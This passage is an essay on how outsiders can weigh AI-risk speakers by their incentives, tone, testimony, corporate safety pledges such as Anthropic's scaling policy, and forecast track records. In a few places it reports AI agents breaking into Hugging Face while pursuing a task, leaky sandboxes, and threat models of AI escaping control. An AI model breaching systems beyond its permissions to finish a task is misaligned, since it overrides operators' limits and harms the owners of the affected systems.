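Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, thinks current methods are not enough to reach human-level AI. In an interview with the South Korean newspaper 아시아경제, *마커스 "AGI 가능하지만 현 AI는 패턴 인식기일 뿐"* (2026), he called language models pattern recognisers that fail in unfamiliar situations. He thinks human-level AI is possible, but only if researchers combine neural networks with older methods based on explicit symbols and rules. He doesn't expect extinction, but he thinks AI could seriously harm humanity through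 bioterrorism, disinformation or military mistakes. He also called making AI follow human intentions the most important long-term problem, as a safety researcher might.

By the autumn Marcus was mostly arguing for regulation. He said that the industry's self-regulation was "not enough" in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that he warned AI would lead to deaths. In his September post about the BBC clips, Marcus wrote that he was "not at all sure" AI would ever attack humans on its own, or get very far if it did. This doubt is a weaker position than LeCun's denial.

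Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, April 2025) rejects the idea of AI as something like a separate species. It calls electricity and the internet "normal" too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that many steps lie between a new capability and its effect on society. People can intervene at each step, so how fast laboratories improve their models matters less than it seems to.

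Narayanan's favourite example is programming. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he says that AI now writes most code, yet the number of software engineers is still growing because people decide what to build and take responsibility for the result. He expects the larger effects of AI to take decades. But he calls existential threats "valid things to worry about" and says he is glad people are researching them.

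He and Kapoor most firmly oppose extraordinary government action, such as deciding which models companies may release. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight Institute published in May 2026, they accept that people will misuse AI for cyberattacks. They argue that restrictions would delay this by only a few months, because competitors and freely downloadable models soon catch up. They would rather fund resilience, such as helping hospitals and power grids find their own security holes, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They also admit that slow adoption of AI by organisations doesn't hold attackers back. Their reassuring argument about jobs therefore doesn't cover misuse, where the harm depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

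### Three winners of one prize

LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Anyone who believes Hinton about extinction because of that award has just as much reason to believe LeCun. Hinton's Nobel Prize doesn't change this, because he won it for work on neural networks too.

In the unreliable field of the earlier tables, a laureate's worry multiplies a listener's odds of danger by 1.5, and a laureate's lack of worry divides them by 1.5. Hinton is worried and LeCun isn't, so their opinions cancel out. Bengio is also worried, which would raise a listener's estimate from 10% to 14%. This calculation assumes the three reached their opinions independently, but LeCun worked in Hinton's group and all three have known one another's arguments for decades.

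The laureates' two-to-one split is more informative. If each laureate had a 95% chance of being right about the danger, the chance of such a split would be about 14%. If each had a 60% chance, the chance of a split would be 72%. A split is therefore about five times as likely if the laureates are poor judges of this question as if they are good ones. Three people are a tiny sample, but their disagreement should make a listener trust eminence less on both sides.

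### What they stand to gain

LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which earlier this year raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion from investors including Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. His company becomes more attractive if investors decide that language models are a dead end, so he has a large stake in that claim.

But he was making this criticism before he had a company that could benefit from it. In The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, an article about his departure from Meta, he says many people there would have liked him to stop calling language models a dead end. Meta was spending heavily on them, and he says staying became "politically difficult". Someone who criticises his employer's main project and later founds a company on the same criticism probably believes it.

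LeCun's record at Meta doesn't make his denial of extinction risk more credible, because that position suited both Meta and AMI. Meta sells AI products, and AMI needs customers for its own. LeCun is more worried that large technology companies will shape the rules to protect themselves from new competitors, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*, an Argentine report on the Fortune interview. AMI is one of those competitors. However, a slowdown limited to large language models might help AMI catch up, and he still opposes slowing down.

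LeCun readily applies the stake cue to others. In May, according to TVN24's *Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy*, a Polish report based on an Axios interview, he told the public not to listen to chief executives, because they gain from emphasising the power of what they sell. Anyone who follows this advice should also discount what LeCun, as chairman of AMI, says about world models. In October he called the executives' talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". This doesn't flatly contradict his May remark, which was largely about jobs, but it's fair to ask him whether alarm sells AI.

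LeCun also uses networks as a cue. He points to Dario Amodei's brother-in-law, Holden Karnofsky, as evidence that Amodei belongs to effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk. Amodei denies being an adherent, and Anthropic says its staff hold diverse views. By the same reasoning, Nvidia's investment would tie LeCun to Jensen Huang's reassurances. Each connection shows what a person's friends or backers might like to hear, so a listener who counts one as evidence should also count the other.

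Marcus's interests are smaller and harder to trace. He founded an AI company and sold it to Uber, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He has therefore profited from the industry he criticises, but an old sale gives him no obvious reason to disparage it now. His main stake is his reputation, because he has argued for more than 30 years that neural networks alone are not enough and would lose a good deal of authority if they turned out to be.

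Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter after their thesis and are expanding the thesis into a book, due in 2027. They say the original essay was the most influential thing either of them had done. Like Yudkowsky, they have attached their names to a phrase, so they would have a lot to lose by changing their minds. Kapoor is also a senior fellow at Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, and their May essay opposes licensing rules that would restrict open-weight models. The essay lists the fellowship at the end. Readers can reasonably ask whether the fellowship matters, but other people can measure the essay's main factual claim, that open models are only months behind closed ones.

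### Rude speakers and polite ones

LeCun called Amodei "completely deluded" and "crazy", and effective altruism "super toxic". In June he told an audience that Elon Musk's AI company was "kind of a failure" because its founding team had left, according to TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026). Marcus said he "nearly vomited" while watching the BBC's clips. Narayanan and Kapoor write in a more measured tone, as if they expect their opponents to read them.

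A listener who judged by tone would trust the Princeton pair and ignore LeCun, even though his main argument in Seoul, that AI changes things gradually, closely resembles theirs. His complaint about leaky sandboxes also has support from an OpenAI safety researcher, who made much the same criticism that week, as Forlini notes, and gave the labs' poor grasp of cybersecurity as one of the main reasons AI may do great harm. The two draw opposite conclusions because LeCun assumes that the companies will fix their sandboxes and the researcher doesn't.

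LeCun calls Amodei deluded, which might explain why Amodei is wrong, but LeCun has to show separately that he is wrong. Elizabeth Anderson's advice to check whether experts misrepresent their opponents is useful here. LeCun says that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do", but OpenAI didn't ask them to break into Hugging Face. They did it while trying to complete a task, which is close to what safety researchers have been predicting.

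Marcus was also unfair to Jacob Coxon, whose posts he called "tall tales". Marcus may think AI developers' fear of their own technology is unfounded, but Hubinger confirmed that Coxon didn't make it up.

Checking for consistency gives outsiders a misleading result for Marcus, because his claims that AI is overrated and that it will kill people sound contradictory but are compatible. A system that makes mistakes does the most damage when people rely on it, and his example is the armed forces, where an error can be fatal. People can also misuse a machine that isn't very intelligent.

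Marcus's argument about scale has a weakness that outsiders couldn't detect from his tone or consistency. He objected to Senator Sanders's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons because hundreds of millions of people could die in a nuclear war, while the AI danger is "mere speculation". Even if somebody used AI to cause another Covid-19, he wrote, the toll would be about a tenth as large, and by then at least 85% of the planet would support closing or even bombing the data centres. He gives no source for the 85%. A risk that nobody can calculate isn't necessarily small. His argument also assumes that people would notice the danger in time and that shutting the machines down would still work, and safety researchers doubt both.

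Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position slightly. In September 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves. In July 2026, Narayanan told a machine learning conference that it was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement (Narayanan 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work. The change should worry a listener less than a theorist's never adding a condition would. It looks like a sensible response to a year in which the labs began to talk about self-improvement as a plan, though an interviewer could present it as a contradiction.

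They are harder to pin down on how their thesis supports their policy views. They call the thesis "a very weak claim", almost a tautology to many readers, yet they oppose a whole class of strong regulations. A near-tautology can't support that much policy, so the extra support has to come from their separate claims about attackers and defenders. A reader can accept that technology spreads slowly without accepting those claims.

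### Are they contrarians?

Sam Altman has publicly called Marcus a troll. OpenAI had its own emoji of Marcus looking displeased, according to Stephan's interview *„Investoren werden sehr viel Geld verlieren“* in the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. The charge behind the mockery is that skeptics are contrarians who disagree to get invited on television.

Marcus appeared on the BBC, PBS and Fox Business between 15 September and 5 October. *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, on the American politics site Talking Points Memo, recommended him as "highly respected and knowledgable". Narayanan and Kapoor claim on their *About* page that their newsletter has more than 60,000 readers, and their 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, was a bestseller.

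Alarm attracts attention at least as well, however, as Coxon's resignation posts showed. A speaker who enjoys publicity can find it on either side, so the cue has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for choosing between them. Marcus also makes a poor crowd-pleaser, since he attacked Altman, Huang and Sanders in a single post and left few readers with their heroes intact. (There is an audience for people who dislike everybody, but it is probably not the largest one.)

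The word "contrarian" doesn't describe the skeptics' position in the field very well either. Going by the AI Impacts survey, LeCun belongs to a large minority of researchers, though he is more confident than most of them. By contrast, the critics of AZT whom President Mbeki relied on had almost no support in their field.

The skeptics' replies vary in quality. Narayanan told Persuasion that he and Kapoor wouldn't be spending their careers on AI if they didn't take it seriously. That answers the charge of complacency, but people who profit from attention also spend their careers on AI. LeCun said that his "integrity as a scientist" wouldn't let him keep quiet about language models. Anybody could say that, though he was by then in conflict with his employer. Marcus's best defence is that he held his view through years of ridicule.

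Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a more accurate title. They kept "normal" to signal an alternative to talk of superintelligence, but many readers took it to mean that nothing much was happening. Critics who dislike AI also object to the word. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to an education audience, pointed out how different its rhetoric is from that of "snake oil". Narayanan and Kapoor made their names by exposing hype, so it's fair to fault them for choosing a title for effect, though the fault is minor.

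### Fewer witnesses

Sutskever, Murati and Toner all testified about Altman's honesty. No former colleague of LeCun, Marcus, Narayanan or Kapoor seems to have been in a similar position, and people who know those four have said little about them in public. Even Greg Brockman, who is much less famous than Altman, has a named critic from inside OpenAI. Page Hedley, OpenAI's former ethics adviser, told The New Yorker that Brockman kept turning a discussion of arms races back to raising money and winning, as Astral Codex Ten recounts.

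In LeCun's case, most of the public testimony comes from LeCun himself. He said the published test results for Meta's Llama 4 model were "fudged a little bit" because the team used different versions for different tests. His account may be partly secondhand, since he also says he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. However, outsiders had spotted the problem soon after the release. LeCun described Alexandr Wang, who became his boss in 2025, as inexperienced in research, but added that Wang learns fast and "knows what he doesn't know".

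Wang has since disagreed with LeCun about the danger, warning in November that people could lose control of a superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Their disagreement is not evidence of whether LeCun is honest. Alex LeBrun, who used to run engineering at LeCun's laboratory at Facebook, is now AMI's chief executive. People seldom follow a boss they distrust into a new company, so this is mild evidence in LeCun's favour, though LeBrun now has a stake in LeCun's success.

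The best-known comment on Marcus's character comes from Altman, an opponent who has never worked with him. Altman called him a "troll", which is a judgement of his motives and doesn't refer to an incident that anyone could check, as Murati's account of the safety review does.

Narayanan and Kapoor have many co-authors. *At a glance*, a list of their essays, shows that Rishi Bommasani worked with them in 2024 and again in 2026, and researchers don't usually return to collaborators they found careless. Outsiders can also see some of how they treat opponents. They wrote that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI technology had proved "eerily accurate", although they thought he was wrong about its social effects, and they praised him for conceding that mistake in a podcast discussion. When they answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who wants stronger regulation, they quoted the passage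 they were disputing and said which of the proposals they attacked were not his.

The difference in the amount of testimony distorts any comparison with lab heads. Boards, rivals' lawyers and investigative reporters have reasons to question a lab head's colleagues. Few people have a reason to question a professor's. Suppose a listener starts with a 30% suspicion that a speaker habitually misleads colleagues, and uses these invented figures:

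| Speaker | Chance the public hears a complaint if he misleads them | Chance if he doesn't | Suspicion if there is no complaint | Suspicion after a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab head | 60% | 10% | 16% | 72% |
| Skeptic | 6% | 1% | 29% | 72% |

A complaint counts equally against a lab head or a skeptic. The absence of complaints is fairly good evidence in the lab head's favor but almost none in the skeptic's, because people were unlikely to hear of a problem with the skeptic. So the testimony against Altman still counts, but the lack of testimony against Marcus or LeCun doesn't show that either is more honest than he is.

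This gap matters less for some skeptics than for others. Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor mostly publish arguments that readers can examine, and they aren't asking the public to trust them with a powerful AI system. LeCun now has a company, AMI. He said in Seoul that developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft if there were suitable safety standards, and AMI's customers will want to know whether its systems meet such standards. Given his own account of Llama 4, they have good reason to ask someone outside the company.

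## Are past promises and predictions a better guide than manner and motive?

Few people have testified about LeCun or Marcus, but anyone can look up their predictions and the promises made by the heads of AI labs. Once a deadline has passed, a listener can compare the statement with what happened instead of guessing from the speaker's pauses or shareholdings. Goldman thought such comparisons might be a novice's best evidence. Collins and Evans are more doubtful, for reasons that matter in a field as new as AI risk.

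### Credentials, track record and experience

Collins and Evans consider three formal criteria for deciding who is an expert: credentials, track record and experience. Credentials leave out people who learned by doing, such as the Cumbrian farmers. In their 2002 paper Collins and Evans also call the idea that qualifications alone give scientists special authority "misleading and damaging".

A track record of success in the field is better, but Fleischmann had an excellent one and was wrong about cold fusion. The test also excludes newcomers to a public debate, members of the public who rely on ubiquitous or local discrimination, and people in new fields, according to *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, a reader's notes on the 2007 book. The farmers knew how penned sheep would behave, but they had no track record because they had never advised a ministry.

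Collins and Evans prefer experience because it counts the farmers as experts and excludes people who have a certificate but have never worked on the problem. Experience doesn't guarantee competence, since somebody can do a job badly for thirty years. Jacob Coxon had made no well-known forecasts when he resigned from Anthropic at 27, so a track-record test would have excluded him. His work on pretraining at two labs still gave him some knowledge of how fast models improve, though nobody has a track record on AI catastrophes.

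The social cues listed in the 2002 paper include whether the speaker has made unreliable claims in the past, which sounds similar to checking past predictions. Hinton's Nobel Prize is a track record in the formal sense, but it doesn't show whether his public forecasts came true. A layperson can check that without understanding neural networks.

Promises and predictions also test different qualities. A company largely controls whether it keeps a promise, so a broken one is evidence about its honesty, or at least about how far its word can be trusted. A forecaster usually can't control the outcome, so a failed forecast is evidence about competence.

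### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its models. It defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic later described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

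On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that has no pledge to pause. It kept the safeguards it already had, but turned some more demanding ones, such as security against theft by hostile states, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals, which it said were not "hard commitments".

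Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. It added that governments had acted slowly and that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

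Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had said that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he conceded that it had been "easy to get the impression" of a binding promise. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the post, one critic said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specifics about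 who had promised what.

The old text gives both sides some support. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. A careful reader could therefore have known that the promise was conditional, but the condition was in a footnote. The critic on LessWrong also objected, more basically, that a company hasn't committed itself to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment at any time. He is right, and the objection applies to every lab's voluntary policies.

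Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said the training delay was proactive and not a response to any particular risk, so the old pledge wouldn't necessarily have required it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. That makes the pause look like less of a sacrifice, although Anthropic couldn't be sure beforehand how investors would react, and Amodei called the delays costly.

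Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He adds in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This new conditional promise is much weaker than the 2023 promise because it has no threshold, test or outside judge, and takes effect only if the company changes its mind.

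### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI made a comparable pledge in July 2023, when it announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Compute is computing power, which is scarce at AI labs. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that the team had never received the promised share. Altman replied publicly that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and said the company was committed to doing it.

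OpenAI's pledge covered only the computing power it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the promised amount became a smaller share of its total with every new data centre. The pledge's four years run until July 2027, so it hasn't strictly expired. Outsiders can't see how OpenAI divides its computing power, and the company seems never to have announced dropping the pledge.

Anybody could discover Anthropic's reversal by reading two public documents, but people learned about OpenAI's only because employees left and talked to reporters. A listener who counts announced reversals will therefore judge the more open company more harshly.

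### When is a change of position learning?

As the Cumbrian case showed, a change of position doesn't by itself count against a speaker. One useful test is whether the reason for the change was new. Anthropic's 2026 argument that competitors might race ahead wasn't new, because the first version of its policy had already allowed for reckless rivals. The company had better grounds for saying it had learned something about testing, after two years of ambiguous results, and about governments, since it had hoped that pledges like its own would lead to regulation.

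Another test is who benefits from the change. Dropping the pledge freed Anthropic from a constraint, and a company has little motive to look hard for flaws in an argument that frees it. In the same LessWrong thread, one commenter told the critic that his view of these policies had "aged better than mine" and promised to write about why. It's easier to believe that this commenter had learned something, because the admission was mildly embarrassing and brought no obvious benefit.

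The timing of the change is only weak evidence of Anthropic's motive. Anthropic announced it before reaching the levels where the pledge would have been hardest to keep, which is better than ignoring the pledge when it applied. But a company that never meant to pause would also want to drop the pledge early. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* links the change to pressure from the Pentagon, which was then in a dispute with Anthropic. The coincidence suggests a connection, but Anthropic didn't mention the Pentagon in its own explanation, and Karnofsky's reasons would have applied without that pressure.

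Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably, because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than keep a commitment on paper that it wouldn't follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Chris Painter, the director of METR, liked the new reports but worried about "frog-boiling", in which a company justifies a series of small steps that add up to a large change.

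Anthropic's critics have shown that the pledge was less reliable than it seemed, but not that anyone at Anthropic was lying in 2023. The difference may not matter much in practice. Someone deciding how far to rely on a lab's next voluntary pledge needs to know what happens when it becomes hard to keep, and in these two cases the pledge did not hold. Two cases are very few, and the November delay counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour. The company delayed even though in June it had still been warning that a unilateral slowdown could backfire, as reported in The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026).

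### Five forecasts

The forecasts below come from all three groups. Each had a checkable date or outcome, though the verdicts depend on how strictly one reads the wording.

| Who | When | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Wrong for the industry; he says true at Anthropic |
| Hinton | 2016 | AI will do better than radiologists within five years | Wrong; true later of some image-reading tasks |
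| Authors of *AI 2027* | April 2025 | AI will score 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025 | Wrong; about 75% |
| Marcus | December 2022 | GPT-4 will still make up facts | Right |
| LeCun | January 2022 | A model trained on text will never learn that an object moves with the table it sits on | Wrong |

In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he expected a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months. In twelve months, he said, AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. The six months ended in September. Google's chief executive had put the share at his company at well over 30% that spring, and few large firms claimed anything near 90%. In October, Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, which was a narrower claim than the one he made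 in March.

The people who mocked Amodei often got the forecast wrong as well. He had said in the same answer that programmers would still have to specify the goals and the design, which headlines about the end of programming left out. By 2026 Narayanan, a critic of AI hype, was saying that AI writes most code. Amodei was too early, but he was closer than anyone who had thought the idea absurd. He also didn't say whether he was counting all code, including throwaway scripts, or only code in finished products, and the two could give very different percentages.

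Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only reading images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

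Hinton's correction is partly fair, because software now matches doctors on some kinds of scan. But his advice was about training people, and radiologists do much besides read images. Judging him by his experience, as Collins and Evans prefer, would have helped a listener here. Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades but had never run a radiology department, so he was close to an ordinary citizen on the future of radiologists.

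*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, made predictions for 2025 that its writers graded in February 2026. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed they had predicted, while most of their descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that speed, events that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen in about the spring of 2029. People who grade themselves can choose what to count, but these writers reported that progress was slower than they had predicted, and readers can check the published test scores. When the scenario came out, its writers thought 2027 was roughly the single most likely year, and their median estimates were later, so the title is a poor test of their forecasts.

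Marcus's best-known claim is the title of an essay he published in March 2022, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. ChatGPT appeared that November, and people have quoted the title against him ever since. He says he was writing about reliability problems that bigger models alone wouldn't solve. Nobody can settle the dispute, because the title gives no way to measure a "wall" and no date for it. The claim's vagueness means he gets less credit for it but can't be clearly proved wrong.

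Marcus was more specific that December, when he predicted that GPT-4 would still invent facts and reason unreliably. OpenAI admitted both flaws when it released the model in March 2023. The forecast was correct but fairly safe, since GPT-4's predecessors had the same flaws. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about ten tasks that include following the plot of a new film and writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. At those odds Brundage should be at least 91% sure of winning, while Marcus need only think he has a 9% chance. The bet is therefore stronger evidence of Brundage's confidence than of Marcus's.

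LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if someone pushes a table, the object on it moves too, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text was "never gonna learn about this" because the information wasn't in any text. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. A defender can reply that a correct sentence about a table isn't the same as a working grasp of physics, which is LeCun's real subject and the reason his company trains models on video. That may be so, but he made an absolute prediction about an example that anyone could test by typing a question.

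Amodei, Hinton and *AI 2027* expected things too soon, and LeCun ruled out something that soon happened. A listener who notices which way a speaker has erred can shift that speaker's next forecast a little in the opposite direction instead of discarding it.

### Fame and accuracy

The psychologist Philip Tetlock did the best-known work on whether prominent experts forecast well. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he scored more than 82,000 probability forecasts made over about two decades by 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. On average, their forecasts were little better than giving every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

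In Tetlock's study of political experts, those whom journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues and tended to be less accurate. He attributes this partly to style of thought. Hedgehogs, his name for people who explain most things with one big idea, forecast less accurately than foxes, who draw on many ideas, but they give better interviews. Several speakers on AI risk, including Yudkowsky and LeCun, are famous for one big idea. Tetlock's results may not hold for scientists talking about their own technology, but they are a good reason not to treat frequent television appearances as a sign of accuracy.

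Quieter forecasters have done badly on AI too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier questions about world events. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their AI systems had reached that standard. The institute found that, across four questions about AI test results, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

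The standard way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question the superforecasters score about 0.95 and the experts about 0.84, both far worse than 0.25. One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 2.3% chance do happen about once in 43 times. Four misses in the same direction are harder to explain by bad luck, though the questions were similar, so one surprise could have caused all four.

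These forecasters had better track records than anyone else in the table, and they still underestimated AI. Their skill at forecasting elections and wars evidently didn't carry over to AI. On this thin evidence, a listener should expect AI to do better on tests than careful panels predict, and to change workplaces more slowly than the heads of labs predict.

### How much a short record shows

Five forecasts by five people can't establish that any of them is a good forecaster. Suppose a good forecaster is right 70% of the time on questions where a guesser would be right half the time. Each correct forecast has a likelihood ratio of 1.4 (0.7/0.5) in favour of skill, and each wrong one has a ratio of 0.6 (0.3/0.5). Somebody who gets three out of five right has a combined ratio of 0.99, so the listener has learned almost nothing about their skill. Seven out of ten gives 2.3, and fourteen out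 of twenty gives 5.2. Few speakers on AI risk have made twenty clear forecasts with deadlines that have passed.

The forecasts that people remember are also a biased sample. A good forecaster who made 50 predictions would still get about 15 wrong, so a critic could list only those and a supporter only the other 35. The radiologist remark is famous because it was wrong. A list of someone's worst predictions is therefore weak evidence unless it also gives the total number they made. Praise from an opponent, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's praise for Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions, is stronger evidence.

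Even that praise covered only his predictions about technology, not those about society. If accuracy doesn't carry over between those two, there is little reason to expect it to carry over from predicting next year's test scores to predicting whether a machine far more capable than people would stay under control. Forecasters can extrapolate test scores from past results, but they have no such data on AI takeovers.

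Nobody could confirm a forecast of extinction, and survival doesn't easily refute one. If Hinton is right that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of taking control, people will most likely be safe anyway, so their survival would be only weak evidence against his view, with a likelihood ratio of 0.8 to 0.9 relative to the view that there was never any danger. Yudkowsky is nearly certain that superhuman AI would bring disaster, so survival would count heavily against him, but only after somebody had built such an AI. Safety researchers earn some credit for foreseeing something like the attack on Hugging Face, but that doesn't show that a more capable system would escape for good.

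### What to check in an hour

A listener can check one speaker on one subject in an hour. The best starting point is the speaker's exact words, from a transcript or recording, because headlines often leave out the deadline or the word "may". The listener can write down what the speaker said would happen, by when, how anyone would measure it and how sure the speaker was. A claim with no deadline or no measure can't be scored, and a speaker who makes only such claims has avoided being tested.

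Next, it is worth searching for the speaker's name with "prediction" and "wrong", which will find the misses listed by critics, and with "predicted" and "right", which will find the successes listed by supporters. It takes longer to find out whether speakers have ever scored their own predictions, but this is the most informative thing to look for. Hinton's admission about radiologists and the *AI 2027* grades are examples. A speaker who explains away every miss will be hard to learn from.

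Company promises are easier to check because the documents are public and have short summaries. Old versions usually survive in web archives even if a company removes them. The listener should read the footnotes, look for words such as "unless", "intend" and "goal", and ask who decides whether the condition has been met. Anyone who did this with Anthropic's policy in 2025 would have found the exception that critics later complained about.

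A listener can write down claims that haven't come due and check them later, without relying on someone else's choice of examples. Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It will be easy to see whether the framework appears on time, but harder to judge whether it binds the company to anything. OpenAI's date for AI that designs its own successors is March 2028, and the six-to-twelve-month window in Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents ends in September 2027. If nothing has happened by then, he can say that the companies did spend more time on safeguards, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether he is right.
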